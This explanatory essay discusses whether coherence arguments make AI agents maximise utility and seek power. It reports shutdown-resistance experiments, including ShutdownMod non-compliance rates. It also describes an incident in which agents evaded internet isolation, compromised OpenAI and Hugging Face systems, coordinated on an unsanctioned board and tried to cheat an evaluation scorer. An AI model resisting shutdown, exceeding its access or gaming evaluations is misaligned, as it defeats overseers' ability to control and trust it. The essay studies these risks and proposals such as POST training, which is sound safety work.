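One could assign the agent a utility of 1 for completing whatever task it has and 0 for anything else. This would predict that it keeps working, but not what it would do if two instructions conflicted or if it had none. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned goal for a long time, but not that it has its own utility function that stays the same across tasks.

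### Training for coherence directly

Developers can train models to be coherent instead of waiting for selection or competition to make them so. Buchanan and Foster trained models to follow a utility function over portfolios. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes a more general method that doesn't require anyone to choose the utility function. It uses theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers fits some set of beliefs, some utility function, or both. Each theorem provides a penalty that is zero when the answers fit and grows the further they are from fitting. Developers can calculate the penalty from the model's answers without knowing which are correct.

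For probabilities, Andrews uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which Andrews and Sarkar measured. For preferences, he uses the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem about someone who spends a budget at changing prices.

Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on fruit each day:

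| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges |

On Monday, the model could have bought Tuesday's basket for 8 dollars and spent another 2 dollars on extra fruit, but it chose Monday's basket. If more fruit is better, the model must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost 8 dollars, and the model chose Tuesday's basket instead. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

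Afriat's condition rules out such conflicts, including those across longer chains of purchases. Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies the condition if and only if some continuous, concave utility function, under which more is always better, fits all of them. This function must assign the same basket the same utility every day, unlike the twitching creature's, so a set of choices can fail the test.

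To measure the size of a violation, we can ignore small savings. Let e be a number between 0 and 1, and count the model as having turned down basket s on day t only if

cost of s on day t ≤ e × amount spent on day t

Afriat's efficiency index is the highest e at which no conflict remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values), and the penalty is 1 minus the index. In the example, each rejected basket cost 8 dollars out of 10, so the conflict lasts until e falls to 0.8, and the penalty is 0.2. If the model had instead bought 4 apples and 3 oranges on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, each basket would have been over budget on the other day, at 11 dollars. The model would not have turned down either basket to buy the other, so the penalty would be zero.

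The last penalty, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together. The model might divide its money between bets that pay if it rains and bets that pay if it doesn't. Suppose the price of rain bets rises relative to the others, and the model then buys more rain bets and fewer of the others. No fixed probability of rain, combined with a single concave utility function for money, can explain its choices both before and after the price change. As with the fruit, the penalty depends on how far we must relax the test to remove all the conflicts.

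Andrews ran no experiments for the paper. His own results are two proofs about the penalties. Afriat's index can equal 1 despite a conflict if a rejected basket cost exactly the amount spent. Andrews proves that if the prices are random and the model always spends its whole budget, such ties have probability zero, so an index of 1 guarantees that a utility function fits. He also proves that his version of Echenique and Saito's test gives a penalty of zero exactly when their condition holds, and that a computer can calculate it by solving a series of linear programs. At fixed prices, the penalty changes continuously with the model's purchases as long as every possible payoff is positive. Continuity is useful in training because the penalty can fall as the model gets closer to coherence, even before it is perfectly coherent.

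Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average on Afriat's index, higher than people in comparable experiments. But each question involved only two goods, and the experiment used relatively few budgets, so tests with more of both might find more conflicts. Wen found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its choices considerably less consistent. Andrews knows of no one who has applied Echenique and Saito's test to a language model.

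He suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and wording the same choice in several ways, so that the penalty also covers inconsistencies caused by the wording. He doesn't require the model's answers to agree across roles, since it isn't clear that they should.

Andrews stresses that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model pursues. A model that always spends its whole budget on apples gets a penalty of zero, and so does one that buys only oranges. If developers used his method on an agent told to run a shop profitably and generously, they could remove its inconsistent discounts by giving it a fixed trade-off between profit and generosity. They could also get a penalty of zero by making it care only about profit.

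## What follows if the arguments do not apply?

If coherence arguments don't apply to a language model, we lose one reason to expect it to maximise expected utility. But the forecast that advanced AI will gather resources and resist shutdown also depends on other premises. In full, the reasoning goes:

1. The system has preferences about what happens in the world.
2. Pressure to avoid losses makes those preferences coherent, so the system maximises expected utility.
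3. Under most utility functions, having more resources and staying switched on lead to higher expected utility.
4. So the system will probably seek resources and resist shutdown, unless its developers have managed to give it an unusual utility function.

Coherence arguments support only the claim that avoiding losses leads to maximising expected utility. Where the reasoning breaks depends on what is supposed to have the preferences:

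| Candidate | Where the reasoning breaks |
|---|---|
| The trained network | It may have no preferences, and no trade can leave it worse off |
| A single conversation | Its preferences may form only as it goes along, so there may be nothing for losses to correct |
| The character in the text | It may have preferences, but text prediction doesn't penalise the network when the character loses out |
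| A system with memory, tools and a task | It can suffer real losses, but it can avoid them and still have gaps in its preferences |

The later steps might still hold for the system with tools, even without the claim about expected utility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that such scenarios treat an AI as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas a chatbot's answers are random selections from plausible continuations of a conversation. This is a fair point about chatbots, but a system can select at random and still pursue an aim. For example, an agent might choose at random among five ways of fixing a program and keep trying until one works, ending up with a working program by a different route each time.

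### Do most goals call for power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of coherence arguments for that assumption. He asks what we could predict about the agent's choices if we knew nothing about its goals. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

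Suppose such an agent can go to a small airport with flights to Cardiff and Bangkok, or a larger one that also has flights to Amsterdam. The larger airport is better if Amsterdam is the agent's favourite, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise the airports are equally good and the agent tosses a coin, so it chooses the larger airport two thirds of the time. Tarsney proves more generally that a random agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first gives it every option the second does, and more. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays switched on can usually either do nothing, which has much the same effect as being off, or do something else.

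If a position gives the agent more options for pursuing any aim, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it. Money and computing power may come close to providing such a position, since they help with many different aims.

But most real choices open some options and close others. In one of Tarsney's examples, with cities added here, an agent chooses between two routes that lead to lotteries, all of which give a 1/6 chance of Amsterdam. The first route leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Cardiff and a 1/3 chance of Bangkok. The second offers a choice between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of Cardiff and a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, and the other with a 1/6 chance of Cardiff and a 2/3 chance of Bangkok. The second route offers more choice, but an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok will still avoid it. A random agent is equally likely to take either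 route. Tarsney concludes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects predictions to be better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that random desires only bias an agent towards particular choices and don't guarantee them. These include biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes his work to show that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what AI systems want. Tarsney and Gallow agree that there is some bias towards keeping options open, but Gallow doesn't count power among the goals that most agents would share.

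Training doesn't choose goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not apply to trained systems. Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves its results for perfectly optimal behaviour and leaves learned behaviour to future work. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) accounts for training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the best behaviour on its training data. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can either shut down or move to one of nine states that it can keep returning to. If it cares enough about the future, shutting down is best only if it has a higher reward than all nine states. Swapping the ten rewards around gives functions that fit the training data equally well, so shutting down is best for at most one in ten of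 them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to stop when asked in many situations will probably do so in a new one. Thorstad also points out that agents can have several goals. Staying switched on might help an agent finish a report but conflict with its goal of doing what its user asks.

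### Resisting shutdown without maximising utility

An agent can have a reason to seek power without having a complete utility function. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that strategic planning gives an agent an incentive to gain power, because power helps it carry out its plans. The agent needs an objective and some understanding of what would help achieve it, but it doesn't need to compare every pair of lotteries.

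Thornley has proved a similar theorem about shutdown. As Thorstad explains, it concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from later choices and doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself. It doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the agent that runs a shop with no settled trade-off between profit and generosity could still prevent its own shutdown, because it prefers running the shop to being switched off.

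Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. The request may be evidence that someone has noticed a danger, and even if it isn't, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply. The theorem therefore does not establish what an agent would do once someone had asked it to stop.

Thorstad discusses earlier experiments in which three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) were warned that continuing to solve maths problems would trigger their shutdown. They kept solving the problems and avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. In a follow-up test of three models, the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. This suggests that unclear instructions caused at least some of the resistance.

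In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took records of agents partway through programming work, inserted a request to shut down, and let the model verify with a digital signature that the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. In a smaller run on those tasks without the signature check, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%, whereas Fable 5's rate in the main test was zero.

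Some of these failures look like persistence with a task. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not submitted its finished work. On Terminal-Bench 2, models put the task first in 22% of the non-compliant responses and called the request suspicious in 39%. Biyani and colleagues warn that these stated reasons don't establish the models' motives.

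A fixed preference for continuing would also not explain why the wording mattered. In the developer conversations, models failed to comply with 2.7% of direct requests to stop but only 0.4% of requests that mentioned a human overseer. Both kinds of request asked for the same thing. A low rate of non-compliance does not show that a model has no preference for continuing. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files and query results and included no signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of 32, and Qwen stopped for none. Gemini may simply have been more willing to follow anything that looked like an order.

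### The Hugging Face incident

Inconsistent choices don't make a system safe. Suppose someone tells an agent to steal a competitor's customer list. The agent could still copy the list even if it had circular preferences among three fonts for its report and priced the same bet differently in different sessions. Inconsistency would protect the competitor only if it disrupted the theft, for instance if the agent kept changing its mind about whether to copy the list.

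In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity abilities under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, then spent days trying to get its scorer to accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and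 Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and that the motive METR reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

The incident is strong evidence that current agents can pursue an aim over many steps, coordinate with one another and gain access that nobody gave them. The agents seem to have gained this access as a means to a narrow end, as Carlsmith's argument would predict. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the agents had complete preferences or satisfied the independence axiom.

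It is much less informative about utility functions. To fit one, researchers would need to know how the agents traded one outcome against another, such as how much risk of discovery they would accept for a higher score, and whether they would make the same trade in a different setting. Even the agents' aim is uncertain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". An agent seeking only the answers would have stopped once it had them, while one trying to understand the scorer might have continued. OpenAI's August account describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These descriptions would lead to different utility functions and different predictions about what the agents would do next time.

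Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from language models that had turned against them, even if the models knew they were exploitable. This safeguard would be unreliable because, as he concedes, a system that sees its earlier choices can avoid the losses, and agents that can share a message board could also share a record of their trades.

### Training agents to ignore how long they run

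Thornley's theorem applies only to agents that prefer staying on to being shut down, or the reverse. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues therefore propose training agents to have neither preference. They call their condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole course of events, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown.

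An agent that collects coins can satisfy POST and still prefer four coins in five steps to three coins in five steps, but it must have no preference between either of these and one coin in two steps. No utility function fits these preferences, because they have the same kind of gap as those of the person choosing between the egg and the album, though here the gap is deliberate.

Suppose the agent may shut down after two steps or five, and can spend a coin to make the longer run more likely. Whichever length it runs for, spending the coin leaves it with one coin fewer than it could have had in a run of that length. An agent that makes the comparison separately for each length will therefore keep the coin. This conclusion requires an assumption beyond POST, that the agent judges gambles one length at a time.

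As Thorstad describes the experiments, the researchers measure two things:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (most coins the best policy would collect on average in length l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. If it chooses each length half the time, and collects all the available coins in the short runs but three quarters of them in the long ones, its usefulness is 0.875.

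The training method reduces the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays ten games without remembering the earlier ones. In each game it chooses one of two lengths and can earn 1 point for doing as well as possible at that length. Each earlier game of the same length multiplies that reward by 0.9. The agent can earn about 6.5 points in total if it always chooses the same length, but about 8.0 on average if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. So the reward favours choosing the length at random and then doing well at whichever length is chosen.

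In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents that collect coins on a grid and on two small language models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. On new grids, the agents were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. The language models scored close to the maximum on both measures.

The researchers then gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of question, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues found these results:

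| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | fell from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer | fell from 0.59 to 0.01 | fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

How well the method appears to work therefore depends on how the software picks an answer. Qwen would influence shutdown on about 1% of these questions with greedy selection, but about 30% of the time with sampling at temperature 1.

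A later version of the test covered four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new training than with fine-tuning on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain from influencing it. The method seems to carry over to some new situations, but the tests still consist of answers to questions, so they don't show how a capable agent with access to its own controls would behave.

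Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less effective. He compares their reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that considers each length separately ignores the benefit of making its run longer. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 99, a neutral agent will collect 50 on average, while one that always chooses the long game will collect 99.

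An agent may have no preference about how long it runs. How much this matters depends on who is supposed to decide that. If the operator is, the agent gives up nothing it should have by leaving the decision to the operator. But a delivery robot with no such preference might not recharge its battery. Developers would need a way to get it to recharge without also giving it a reason to resist its operator.

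### What a fitted utility function is good for

Fitted utility functions can be useful even if the coherence arguments don't apply. Developers could fit one before and after an update, using the same questions and settings, and look more closely at any topic whose ranking had changed. They could also use fitted utility functions to look for bias in advice, since Slama and colleagues found that models' rankings closely predicted which charities they recommended. A developer who has trained a model to follow a particular utility function could check whether the training worked by fitting one to the model's choices among new options.

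These uses require care about what counts as a preference. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes perhaps the weakest useful assumption for learning preferences from random choices, which is that someone prefers one option to another exactly when they choose it more than half the time. GPT-4o's choice between the car and the 3,000 dollars doesn't meet this condition, because it chose whichever option came first.

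Claims about a model's "values" usually need more evidence than a fitted function provides:

| Claim | What would still need checking |
|---|---|
| It values lives in one country more than lives in another | Whether it was comparing the lives or the news, and whether it gives the same answer after reasoning |
| It cares more about animals than another model does | How to put the two models' utilities on the same scale |
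| It will work harder for outcomes it ranks highly | Whether the prize affects the quality of its work |
| It wants to stay switched on | Whether it resists a genuine request to stop, in many settings and wordings |

A model whose choices fit a utility function poorly may still have dangerous aims. For example, an agent can have inconsistent preferences about fonts and still steal a customer list.
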